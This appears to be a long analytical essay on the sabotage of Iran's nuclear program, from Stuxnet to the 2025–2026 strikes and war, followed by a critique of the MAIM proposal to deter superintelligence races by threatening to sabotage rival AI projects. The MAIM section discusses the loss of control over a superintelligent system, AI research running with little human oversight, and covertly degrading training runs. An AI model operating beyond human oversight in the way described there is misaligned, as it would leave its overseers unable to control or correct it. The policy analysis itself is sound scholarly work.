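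The fires damaged objects, so by the Tallinn experts' minimum standard the hack was a use of force, as Stuxnet was. According to ANI, however, the French government accused Iran of violating international law and UN norms but did not call the hack an armed attack. It summoned the ambassador, sought European sanctions and reserved the right to take measures it might not disclose. The foreign minister said these could include cyber measures (Irish, 2026, *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*). France probably had good reason to avoid the term "armed attack", which would have increased the pressure to respond with force.

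Later that month General Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber forces, confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive operations against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. *UK confirms offensive cyber operations targeting Russia, China, Iran, North Korea* (News, 2026) describes this as the first such public confirmation by a senior British commander. He said opponents had to understand that their operations would have consequences. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether any of the British operations damaged equipment.

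### Whether Stuxnet made sabotage normal

Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, says in Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) that few could doubt American skill after Snowden's leaks and the disruption of Iran's enrichment. He thinks this "emboldened" rivals to catch up quickly and did not lead them to attack less.

The NSA's view of the bank attacks partly supports this claim for Iran, but the claim is harder to show for Russia or China. Healey also groups Stuxnet with Snowden's leaks, which revealed vast American spying and gave other governments a separate reason to build up their forces.

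The dates support the view that states would have headed this way even without Stuxnet. American military lawyers were already studying "computer network attack" in the late 1990s. The cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia and the start of the Tallinn project all came before Stuxnet was discovered. US Cyber Command began work in May 2010, a month before VirusBlokAda found the malware. Sabotage of nuclear programs is older still. In 1979 saboteurs bombed a French warehouse and damaged parts for Iraq's future reactor, an attack many attribute to Israel.

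Stuxnet probably made it harder for the United States to object when others attacked infrastructure. American diplomats argued for the 2015 norm after the press had described their government's part in sabotaging a nuclear plant, and any state they accused could bring that up. But no government is known to have held back from such attacks before 2010 because it thought they were forbidden, and then changed its mind because of Natanz. Russia had reasons for attacking Ukraine's grid that did not depend on Stuxnet.

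The case that Stuxnet set a precedent is stronger for counterproliferation alone, but it applies to very few states. Most of the attacks that other governments are accused of were meant to punish, frighten or disrupt. Only the United States and Israel are known to have used malware to hold back another country's nuclear or missile program, or to have seriously planned to. The attempt in North Korea and the plan for Fordow suggest that Stuxnet gave them an example to build on. Both targets, North Korea and Iran, were much weaker than the United States.

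## 2018 to 2026: from covert sabotage to open war over Iran's program

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement and began restoring sanctions. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for about a year and started exceeding them in mid-2019, so its program was already growing again when a new series of explosions and killings began in 2020. That makes it hard to tell how much of Iran's later escalation was a response to sabotage and how much to sanctions. By 2025 Israel and the United States were openly bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

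### The explosions at Natanz

In the summer of 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Officials who spoke to the New York Times said Israel had planted a bomb. That September Iran announced that it was building a replacement hall inside a mountain nearby. Outside analysts identify the hall's location as the site now called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump was threatening to bomb six years later.

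The second explosion did more damage. On April 9, 2021, President Rouhani inaugurated a cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges, a much more productive model than the IR-1. Two days later, a bomb destroyed the independent power supply for the plant's centrifuges. A rotor that suddenly loses power slows uncontrolled through its natural frequencies, so a blackout can break many machines at once. The head of the Iranian parliament's research center suggested that several thousand centrifuges had been damaged, compared with about 1,000 for Stuxnet.

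Early reports blamed an Israeli cyberattack. Iran ruled that out within a week, and later accounts agreed that the attackers used explosives. Iran says they hid about 300 pounds of explosives in equipment sent abroad for repair. If so, they reached the plant through its outside suppliers, as Stuxnet's operators probably had.

Iran responded within days by enriching uranium to 60%, up from 20%. It also restricted inspectors' access to Natanz, citing security. Intelligence officials had told the New York Times that repairing the plant would take at least nine months, but after seven months the IAEA found 28 of the 31 installed IR-1 cascades enriching again, along with all eight cascades of newer models.

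The explosion probably at least brought forward Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60%. Iran presented the decision as a response to the attack, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Iran might have taken this step anyway, because it was negotiating in Vienna over a return to the 2015 agreement and a higher enrichment level gave it something to trade.

A similar sequence followed other attacks in these years. In June 2021, for example, saboteurs attacked a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj and damaged IAEA cameras there. Iran removed the cameras, suggested that the attackers might have hacked them, and refused for about six months to let the agency install new ones.

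| Attack | What it destroyed | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, summer 2020 | Assembly hall for advanced centrifuges | Began a replacement inside a mountain |
| Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | – | Parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and less access for inspectors |
| Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and perhaps several thousand centrifuges | Enriched to 60% and restricted access to the plant |
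| Karaj, June 2021 | Part of a centrifuge workshop | Kept IAEA cameras out for about six months |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, June 2025 | Much of the known enrichment program | Suspended cooperation with the IAEA |

The connection was less clear than the table suggests, because sanctions and votes at the IAEA also led Iran to enrich more or admit fewer inspectors, sometimes in the same months.

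### The killing of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed at least four people connected with the nuclear program, mostly with bombs attached to cars or placed beside them. One victim, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz and reportedly handled its purchasing. The killings overlapped with the discovery of Stuxnet.

Fakhrizadeh, who was shot on a road east of Tehran, had led the weapons work that American intelligence believed Iran halted in 2003. Israel did not claim the killing, though most accounts attribute it to Mossad. In June 2025, by contrast, Israel announced that it had killed at least 14 scientists in a few days of air strikes.

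Nobody has published a good estimate of how much delay any of this caused. Losing an experienced designer should hurt a small weapons team more than losing one centrifuge hurts a plant. But Fakhrizadeh was by then mainly a manager, and the program had trained many people since the 1980s. His death clearly affected Iranian politics. Days later, parliament passed a law under which Iran raised enrichment from under 5% to 20% in January 2021.

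### Predatory Sparrow

Starting in 2021, a group that calls itself Predatory Sparrow claimed a series of destructive hacks on Iranian companies and services. Iran blames Israel, and Israeli media have hinted that Israel was responsible, but Israel has not confirmed it. In October 2021 the group disabled the payment system at about 4,300 filling stations, and in December 2023 it shut down some 70% of the country's stations.

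Its most unusual attack came in June 2022, against three steelmakers. The group published video that appears to show machinery at Khuzestan Steel spilling molten metal and starting a fire after workers had left the area. If the video is genuine, this is one of very few known cases since Stuxnet in which hackers wrecked industrial equipment. Another victim was Mobarakeh Steel, whose network had probably helped spread Stuxnet in 2010.

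These attacks hit filling stations and steelworks, which play no part in enriching uranium, so they were not counterproliferation. The group described them as a response to Iranian aggression. It wanted Iranians to know about them, whereas Stuxnet's designers had wanted the damage to look like bad workmanship. During the war of June 2025, in the same week that Iran was being bombed, the group destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state bank with ties to the military, and moved about $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex to addresses from which nobody can recover it.

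### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day. Its strikes cut the power at Natanz, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the power loss had very likely destroyed or badly damaged nearly all of the roughly 15,000 centrifuges there. On June 22, American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-buster bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. According to Lawfare, US Cyber Command helped blind Iran's air defenses for the American raid.

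Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. Officials who gave an actual length of time differed widely.

| Source | Delay | What it seems to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked early report of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months | The program as a whole |
| Grossi, June 2025 | Months | Time until Iran could run some cascades again |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | About two years | The program as a whole |
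| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Many years | Ability to develop a weapon |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since Iran could restart a few cascades long before it rebuilt 15,000 centrifuges. The first American report was also preliminary, written within days of the attack. But the longest estimates came from the governments that had carried it out, as was also true of Stuxnet.

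Later events lend little support to the longer estimates of the delay. In February 2026, eight months after the strikes, Trump said Iran had restarted its nuclear program, and the United States went to war partly for that reason. Either the delay was much shorter than two years, or Iran was still far from a weapon and the war began for other reasons. American and IAEA statements from that winter better support the second explanation. The IAEA could no longer inspect the bombed sites, but it had seen no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

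### Cyber operations in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, while talks were still under way. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers" (Nextgov, *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran*, 2026). According to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, they attacked Iranian communications to prepare for the bombing.

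Spying through hacked networks may have mattered more than disrupting them. A senior Israeli defense official told NPR that hacked traffic cameras in Tehran had helped Israel locate Khamenei (Michigan Public, 2026). Lawfare reports that the war began when it did because intelligence officials had learned of a meeting at his compound and confirmed through the cameras and hacked phone networks that it was going ahead. The attackers also disrupted nearby phone towers so that nobody could warn his bodyguards. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* treats this as an example of getting into important networks long before they are needed for an operation.

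It is harder to judge how much the disruption achieved. Caine was describing his own military's work, and no independent analyst has published a measurement of what Iranian radar operators could still see. Iran's internet traffic fell to about 1% of normal, and some Israeli sources attributed the drop to a huge cyberattack. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* lists the shutdown among Iran's own actions but calls its origins unclear. Iran had cut off its own internet before, so the shutdown is poor evidence of what American and Israeli hackers could do.

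Iranian hackers attacked Stryker, an American medical supplier, in March. Evidence suggests they also attacked water systems in at least seven American states that summer. Four affected cities in Minnesota said their drinking water was unharmed. Iranian drones did more damage to computing, hitting three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and knocking out cloud services across the region.

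Bombers broke centrifuges in the 2025 and 2026 wars, and no public account of either war attributes such damage to malware. The attackers used code to help the aircraft get through and find their targets, whereas in 2009 they had used it because they didn't want to send aircraft.

### The uranium nobody can locate

The heaviest fighting ended in April 2026. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, and Grossi said that under it inspectors would return to the enrichment sites (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the inspectors never returned.

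On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure. Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible".

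Grossi reported on November 13 that inspectors could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, almost all of it enriched to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. Before June 2025, they inspected Iranian sites almost daily. In the three months before the report, they visited only the Bushehr power reactor, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Hürriyet Daily News quotes the IAEA as calling its lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

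The 60% stock matters because most of the enrichment work is already in it. If the leftover material still contains 20% uranium-235, making Holdren's 25 kilograms of 93% uranium takes about 46 kilograms of 60% uranium. The value function used for the earlier estimates then gives

$$\Delta U = 25\,V(0.93) + 20.6\,V(0.20) - 45.6\,V(0.60) \approx 69 \text{ SWU}.$$

That is 1.4% of the 5,050 SWU needed when starting from natural uranium. One cascade of 164 IR-1s, at 0.8 SWU each a year, does that much work in about six months, and newer models would be several times faster. The missing stock would be enough for nine such bombs, close to the ten that Grossi has mentioned, according to The Siasat Daily's *IAEA refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and it denies wanting one.

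Sabotaging Iran's centrifuges made sense in 2009 because they still had to do nearly all of the enrichment needed for a bomb. By 2025 they had already enriched much of the uranium, and destroying 15,000 centrifuges did not undo that work unless the strikes also destroyed or buried the uranium. Much of it may be under rubble, but Iran said before the American raid that it had moved material out of Fordow and Natanz, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

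The American government may not know either. It has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that its own information is incomplete. Trump, however, said in September that "we know everybody that's moving" at Pickaxe Mountain, as quoted in Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

Iran has less reason than before to let inspectors back. Mint points out that both wars began a day after the IAEA reported on Iran's program. The attackers had obviously been preparing for longer, so the reports were probably a justification rather than a reason. Iranian officials still accuse the agency of giving cover for the attacks. At the November board meeting, Grossi said of the uranium, "We cannot say where it is." An adviser to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards then threatened that Grossi would get what he deserved (both statements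 are in Infobae's *El régimen de Irán volvió a amenazar a Rafael Grossi* (2026)).

The two sides moved further apart in the following days. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access until it condemned the strikes (JNS's *Iran*). The foreign ministry's spokesman ruled out nuclear talks until the war and the American naval blockade ended (India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*). On December 1 Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", and promised to keep up the blockade. Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to break it (CBS News' *Live Updates*).

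### What bombing Osirak did to Iraq's program

Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a preventive attack that worked. The French-built reactor near Baghdad never operated, so Iraq never got plutonium from it. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 and reaches a less favorable conclusion about the attack.

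Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no full weapons program before the attack. Some scientists and officials were interested in a bomb, but the reactor was poorly suited to making one, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. After the bombing, Saddam Hussein started a secret program to enrich uranium instead. By one commonly cited estimate, its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. This route was harder and slower, and the program was badly run, but she judges that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. The 1991 Gulf War, which began over Kuwait, and the inspections that followed stopped the program.

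The attack therefore made Iraq's technical problem harder and its determination stronger. It can still be defended, because if Iraq had run the reactor for ten years, it might have expelled the inspectors in a crisis and taken the plutonium. Nobody can be sure that Iraq would have been further from a bomb in 1991 without the attack. Unlike Iraq, Syria is not known to have started a larger program after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007, though it had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011.

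Like Iraq, Iran has moved its work underground and away from inspectors after each attack. The table of Iranian responses roughly fits Braut-Hegghammer's finding. But no public evidence shows that Iran secretly decided to build a bomb, which is the most important part of the comparison. Iran also started with an enrichment program far larger than anything Iraq had in 1981.

The attackers also know more about Iran than Israel knew about Iraq. Israel bombed Iraq once and then largely lost track of what Iraq was doing, while American and Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply enough to find its leader. The two countries may be able to spot a new plant and bomb it, as Trump threatens to do at Pickaxe. That could keep Iran from a weapon for a long time, but only through repeated attacks.

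### Substitute, postponement or step towards war

Sabotage did not prevent war in the end, but it may have delayed it, and even a short delay might have been worth the money. The Pentagon put American military spending on the 2026 war at $48.3 billion by November, almost a hundred times the cost of a $500 million operation.

The documented delays from sabotage are too short to explain why war came so late. Stuxnet's damage to centrifuges set Iran back by weeks, and the April 2021 explosion set it back by about seven months. Even generous estimates of the delays from the assembly hall damage and the killing of scientists leave most of the fifteen years between Stuxnet's discovery and the first bombing hard to account for. The 2015 agreement held enrichment below 4% for over three of those years, with inspectors present.

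Israel attacked in 2025, when an attack had become much less dangerous for it and Trump was willing to join. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. The Syrian government, another ally, fell that December. The timing of the attack also had little to do with sabotage failing.

Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in 2018 probably did more to bring about the war than any act of sabotage, because it removed the limits on Iran's program before the explosions of 2020 and 2021 gave Iran further reasons to exceed them. Sabotage does seem to have contributed, mainly because the attacks in those two years helped bring about enrichment to 60% and the loss of inspections, which both later served as arguments for bombing. But Iran had years to reverse those decisions, and the United States could have offered it a reason to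 during that time. Iran's stock of 60% uranium also grew by nearly half between February and May 2025, four years after the explosion at Natanz.

Stuxnet is harder to connect with the war than the later explosions are. Iran did not expel inspectors over it, and five years after Stuxnet was discovered, Iran accepted the strictest limits its nuclear program has ever had. Iranian officials could play down the cyberattack, which left them more room to negotiate than a bomb did. By 2021 the attackers seem to have cared much less about preserving that room.

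## 2025 to 2026: the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

In March 2025, three months before Israel bombed Natanz, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep any one country from racing to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

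### Why a government would attack a rival's AI project

A government with the only superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals could no longer defend themselves, even with nuclear arms. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They would therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expected. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

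They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors with little human oversight. A country that reached this point first might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centers. They liken the covert sabotage to Stuxnet. It could include secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. That is closer to fast16, which corrupted calculations and left the machines intact, than to Stuxnet, but fast16 was not yet publicly known when they wrote.

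### A prediction and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the way states already behave and as something states should work to maintain. Their paper includes the heading "MAIM Is the Default" and also explains how to maintain the regime. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for a general audience, they make only the weaker claim that they expect MAIM to become the default. They also deny that they advocate attacks. Someone can recommend a deterrent and hope it is never used, but governments would still have to prepare the attacks and let their rivals know. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the readiness to attack "must be common knowledge".

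For the policy to work, governments have to see the danger in time, tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and be able to disable the dangerous ones. The threat of sabotage also has to deter rivals without starting a war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for a similar chain of events. He assumes that the United States leads and China considers attacking. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. The table also shows the other outcomes his figures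 imply.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not attack or causes less than six months' delay | 28% |
| China causes a longer delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a longer delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

On these figures, the United States refuses to back down in two out of every five cases in which the sabotage works. Not all of those cases would end in a major war, but that is a high failure rate for a policy meant to bring stability.

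The figures are one researcher's guesses. Delaney counts China as acting only if its attacks cause a delay, so the 25% excludes cases where the United States slows down because it fears an attack, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. His estimate may therefore be too low even for someone who shares his other judgments.

### Whether governments would see the danger in time

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would recognize the danger with enough confidence to act. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as unacceptable. They may also be unsure that AI will decide the balance of power, especially if their own companies are close behind. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's type of language model will lead to superintelligence.

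Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. They say many American security analysts already know the argument about superintelligence, and they assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They also expect norms to change, as they did with nuclear weapons, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

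This reply is convincing about preparation but less so about the decision to attack. The United States prepared Nitro Zeus, a plan to attack Iran's power grid, and then shelved it. A government can spy on a program and plan against it without being sure how dangerous it is, but it would need to be much surer before attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, doubts that there will be a decisive moment to notice. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. People would still need time to test even a brilliant system's discoveries and build factories for its inventions. If so, no single advance would let one country dominate the rest.

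The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve once it does its own research. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect a large acceleration but also have a commercial interest in people believing it. Mazarr's view that progress will be gradual is also a forecast. He concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, so a government that wrongly believed in a sudden leap might still attack.

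According to Delaney, deterrence by sabotage depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves too suddenly, the rival learns of the danger too late. If it improves too slowly, the leader never gains a decisive advantage, so the rival has little reason to attack. He thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

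Outsiders could estimate how close Iran was to having enough enriched uranium for a bomb because they knew roughly how many centrifuges it had and how fast each one worked. Nobody has a comparable measure for superintelligence. Arnold (2025) warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the things governments can count most easily, such as chips and data centers, may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms or ways of learning from less data could matter as much.

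Arnold, a political scientist, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek used far less money and equipment than American companies used for their leading models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. The example shows that counting chips can mislead intelligence agencies, but it doesn't prove they would miss a superintelligence project, because the surprise was mainly about cost.

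He also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the work is spread across many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States alone are developing advanced models. Spying would also add to the tension, because access that lets a government monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the results.

Mistaking a harmless project for a superintelligence project, or missing a real one, could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack what they think is a superintelligence project, but China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In another, they miss a new type of model and China gets superintelligence first.

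A government that fears the missed project more than the needless attack will act on weak evidence. Suppose an attack costs $W$ through retaliation and escalation, a dangerous project costs $D$ if nobody stops it, and an attack stops the project with probability $s$. A government that simply compares expected costs will attack once it thinks the chance $p$ that the project is dangerous satisfies

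$$p > \frac{W}{sD}.$$

If $D$ is ten times $W$ and the attack is sure to work, a 10% suspicion is enough. If the government's estimates are accurate, nine out of ten projects it attacks at that threshold will be harmless. If the attack works only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%. These numbers are illustrative. The more seriously a government takes the argument for MAIM, the larger $D$ becomes and the less evidence it needs.

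Arnold also warns that a government that thinks its rival is about to attack has a reason to attack first, and that the rival knows this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates such dangers with or without MAIM. They say MAIM would reduce them through talks and verification, for example by checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers.

They are right that states can launch preventive attacks without any such doctrine, as Israel and the United States did against Iran. But the tools for AI-assisted inspection do not exist yet, as Arnold points out. Iran's example also gives reason to doubt that this kind of pressure leads to openness, because Iran responded to the sabotage of 2021 and the strikes of 2025 by letting inspectors see less. Those were actual attacks, though, and a threat alone might have worked differently.

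### Where to draw the line

AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States could advance in steps so small that China would not consider any one of them worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help, as the line for sabotage. They say a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting it. Delaney finds even this line fuzzy, because automation of research can increase gradually. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks the recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if those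 projections are wrong.

They also argue that a deterrent doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get an aircraft shot down, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.

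In both examples, though, the event is easy to see. Everyone would know if the American grid went down, and only the response would be uncertain. But a rival might not know whether a recursion had begun, and even the developers could disagree about whether their research still counted as human-led. Being vague about the response may help a deterrent, but mistakes are more likely when it is unclear whether anyone has crossed the line.

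A precise red line would not be enough either. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment level to within a fraction of a percent, but Iran passed the obvious milestones, nearly 20% in 2010 and 60% in 2021, years before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

### Whether the threat would stop a determined rival

It is uncertain whether a government could reliably disable a rival's project. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue that even if it could, the threat of sabotage might not deter the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The threatened state may as well continue and risk sabotage.

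A simple game shows what this objection depends on. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses it to describe the reasoning of people who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. The paper opposes racing and warns that only the order of the numbers matters.

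Now suppose that one country races alone, and the other sabotages it with probability $q$, leaving it with $x$ points. Racing is worse than restraint if

$$4(1-q) + xq < 3, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1}{4-x}.$$

If sabotage leaves the racing country with nothing, a chance of sabotage above 25% deters it. If the country keeps 2 points, the chance has to exceed 50%. If it keeps 3, the same as it would get through restraint, even certain sabotage gives it no reason to hold back. The RAND objection is, in effect, that $x$, the number of points the country keeps after sabotage, is close to 3.

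Hendrycks and Khoja in effect argue that $x$ is lower. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research. Ignoring repeated warnings would also show its hostile intentions, and its rivals could then justify stronger measures. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop the project, because it would slow the work and push the developers towards less risky methods.

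Part of this reply is right, since a delay can be valuable even if it deters no one. But the stronger measures are the most likely to start a war. If losing the project is not enough of a deterrent, the attacker has to threaten something worse, which also increases the attacker's own risk.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would risk nuclear war to sabotage American AI projects. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attacks on its program are weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would behave.

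Defenders of MAIM answer that a government could show its resolve through small attacks before threatening large ones. This would make the threat more believable and give the rival time to negotiate, but also time to retaliate or speed up its project. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

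Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. This argument has the same legal difficulty as the case for Stuxnet, because acquiring a dangerous capability is different from deciding to attack with it.

### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

MAIM can last only if AI projects remain easy to watch and easy to disable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think both conditions probably hold while advanced models need many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. Projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough to let rival governments monitor and disrupt the work.

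Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race would want the United States to put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. An American politician would struggle to defend the weaker security, because it would leave the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese spies.

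Companies also have ordinary reasons to protect their models, whatever governments think of MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence as a possible alternative to racing but consider it unstable if better security leaves physical strikes as the only threat. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a data center.

Mazarr wants states to move in the opposite direction. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM instead requires each side to keep the ability to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that the decades without nuclear war are not evidence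 that MAIM would work.

### Secret sabotage and open threats

Stuxnet's attackers wanted to delay Iran's program without Iran knowing why its centrifuges broke. A deterrent, by contrast, works only if the rival knows about the threat. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, summarizes the economist Thomas Schelling's requirements for deterrence. A government has to communicate its threat clearly and make it believable. The threat has to change how the rival weighs the harms and benefits of its choices, and the rival has to trust that it will be left alone if it complies.

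Nobody gave Iran a similar reassurance that its centrifuges would stop breaking if it stopped enriching uranium. Fast16's developers were at work even while Iran had suspended enrichment.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet them all. The table applies these conditions to the secret sabotage of Natanz and to a threat against a superintelligence project.

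| Condition | Secret sabotage at Natanz | Threat against a superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| The rival must cross a red line to do the unwanted thing | Nobody tied sabotage to a line | Small steps might never cross one |
| Others can monitor the line | Inspectors counted centrifuges and uranium | Data centers are visible, but new algorithms may not be |
| The rival knows where the line is | Governments demanded a halt but never mentioned sabotage | Governments would have to announce or negotiate one |
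| The rival believes the attacker is able to act | Iran did not know about the malware | Revealing a cyber weapon can ruin it |
| The rival believes the attacker is willing to act | The attackers never claimed responsibility | Doubtful between nuclear powers |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | The broken centrifuges cost Iran weeks | Disputed |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Sanctions seem to have moved Iran more than sabotage did | Unknown |

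It is especially hard for an attacker to prove that it can act with malware. A government that demonstrates a way into a rival's computers helps the rival close it, whereas a nuclear missile still works after the enemy has seen it on parade. Stuxnet's operators lost many of their tools soon after researchers discovered it. Lonergan notes that secrecy makes it hard for governments to signal their cyber capabilities. A believable public threat may therefore have to rely more on missiles than on malware, and missile strikes are the most dangerous part of the escalation ladder.

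Covert sabotage also works poorly as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, but the rival has to notice the attack and understand its purpose. If its engineers blame a failed training run on their own mistakes, they won't learn anything about another government's intentions.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. This is plausible if the aim is only to make projects seem likely to fail. Suspicion of sabotage might even have some effect by itself. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have tampered with American AI systems, which might stop the Americans from trusting those systems for military purposes. But a victim that can't identify the attacker doesn't know whom to negotiate with or what would make the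 attacks stop.

Lonergan expects it to be harder to deter a country from developing superintelligence than from using AI in a particular way, because nobody can yet describe superintelligence clearly or say when a rival is close to it. She also distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which means making someone stop what they are already doing. The United States and China are already developing advanced AI, so demanding that either stop would be closer to compellence.

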